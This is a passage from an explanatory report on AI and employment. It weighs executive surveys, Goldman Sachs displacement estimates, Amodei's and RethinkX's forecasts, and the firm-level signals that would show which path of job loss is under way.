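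Employers report much smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

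### Forecasts of job loss

Forecasts cover a huge range, partly because forecasters are not all measuring the same thing:

| Forecaster | What happens | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey | Employment at their firms falls 0.7% | Within three years |
| Goldman Sachs | Up to 9% of workers lose their current jobs, though many find others | Over roughly a decade |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear | May 2030 |
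| RethinkX | Machines do virtually everything better and more cheaply than people | The 2040s |

Goldman bases its estimate on past technologies, according to 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, a Chinese account of the bank's October note. Historically, each 1% rise in productivity from new technology came with extra departures from jobs equal to 0.5% to 0.6% of employment, and it lowered hiring by about 0.2%. Goldman expects AI to raise productivity by 15% eventually, which implies extra departures equal to 9% of employment (15 × 0.6%) and a further 3% drag from slower hiring (15 × 0.2%).

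The effect on unemployment also depends on how quickly the productivity gains arrive. In the same historical data, a 1% rise in productivity raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points for about two years. At that rate, the whole 15% arriving at once would add about five points to the unemployment rate. If the gains were spread evenly over ten years, they would add perhaps half a point to one point at any one time, because the early effects would fade before the later ones began.

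Goldman also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies badly damaged, including file clerks, travel agents and typists. Employment in them fell by about a quarter on average over five years, mostly because more people left or lost their jobs. Lower hiring played a smaller part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues and the Danish researchers found the opposite pattern for AI. Either AI affects jobs differently from those earlier technologies, or the layoffs have not happened yet.

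Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman, expects job losses from AI to come in the next recession. He found that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady when the economy was growing and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In 25 occupations, employment fell by a further 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. His note appeared in October, when job growth was still holding up. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, against a forecast gain of 90,000, so his prediction may be tested fairly soon.

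In May 2025, Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Less than a third of that time has passed, and nothing close to that has happened. But the payroll study found the largest effects in the group he named, and the trend does not rule out his forecast. The young workers' shortfall grew from 15% to 19% in 11 months. If it keeps growing by four points every 11 months, it will be about 36% in May 2030, and if it keeps growing by the same proportion, it will be about 52%. Two measurements are too few to show which projection is right, and AI is probably not responsible for the whole gap. The shortfall also covers only exposed occupations and is relative to other jobs, so even 52% would not mean that half of entry-level office jobs had gone. Amodei will be right only if displacement speeds up considerably, as it would if general systems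 became good enough to fill junior roles.

RethinkX, a research group that forecasts technological change, argues in *Myth* (2026) that mass displacement of workers does not require artificial general intelligence. It reasons that employers pay for specific tasks, and that a collection of narrow systems in robot bodies could do enough of them. A robot does not need general understanding to fold laundry or weld a seam. Where the software is not good enough, a person could steer the robot remotely while it learns.

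The core of this argument is right, because machines that could only spin yarn or connect calls displaced large numbers of people. But AlphaFold and chess programs, two of RethinkX's examples, are poor evidence, because neither put many people out of work. Remote control also just moves work to an operator at first, and it saves labor only if one person can look after several robots.

The larger difficulty is the number of systems, because if each needs its own data and engineers, the fixed costs that stopped most firms from automating visual tasks would recur thousands of times. General models avoid much of this cost, and in 2026 they began to match specialised programs at controlling robots in simulation. RethinkX expects machines to do virtually everything better and more cheaply than people by the 2040s. Together, those machines would count as general machine intelligence in the economic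 sense, even if none of them resembled a human mind. RethinkX uses that term for a conscious, human-like mind, so it disagrees with other forecasters partly about the definition.

### Observations that would tell the paths apart

National employment is the least useful thing to watch, because a recession or a collapse in data centre construction could look like displacement by AI. Records of individual firms, occupations and workers are more informative:

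| Observation | Most profitable tasks first | Redesigned workflows | General systems in whole roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment in a firm that adopts AI | Falls slowly in a few jobs | Holds steady, then drops soon after a reorganisation | Drops soon after adoption, with little reorganisation |
| Which jobs shrink | The same few occupations in most firms | Different jobs in each firm, depending on what it rebuilt | Most computer-based jobs at about the same time |
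| Who moves first | Firms where the task costs the most in wages | New firms with no old workflow to replace | Firms of every size |
| Where displaced workers go | Other office jobs | Firms that have not yet reorganised | Physical work, or no work |

The evidence so far mostly fits the first column, since hiring has fallen slowly and in a limited set of occupations. A clear sign of a shift to the last column would be both experienced staff and beginners losing work, because a system that can fill whole roles would also have much of the skill people gain through practice. Stronger evidence would be employment falling among bookkeepers, designers and programmers in the same year, at firms that had made few other changes.

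How people fare after losing their jobs is another early signal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over suffer most and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. Older telephone operators also had the most trouble. If the delay in finding work grew from weeks to many months while the rest of the economy was healthy, the alternative jobs would probably be disappearing too.

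If job losses come in a burst during a recession, as Briggs expects, firms might have been able to do without those workers for years and waited for a reason to cut them. The burst would therefore not prove that firms had just finished redesigning their workflows. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know when each firm reorganised, which surveys of AI use seldom cover.

Some new data sources will help measure layoffs but not hiring. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard, built with the state's employment department, that tracks AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims. It should pick up a wave of layoffs quickly, but it will miss graduates whom no firm has hired, because people generally need recent earnings to claim.
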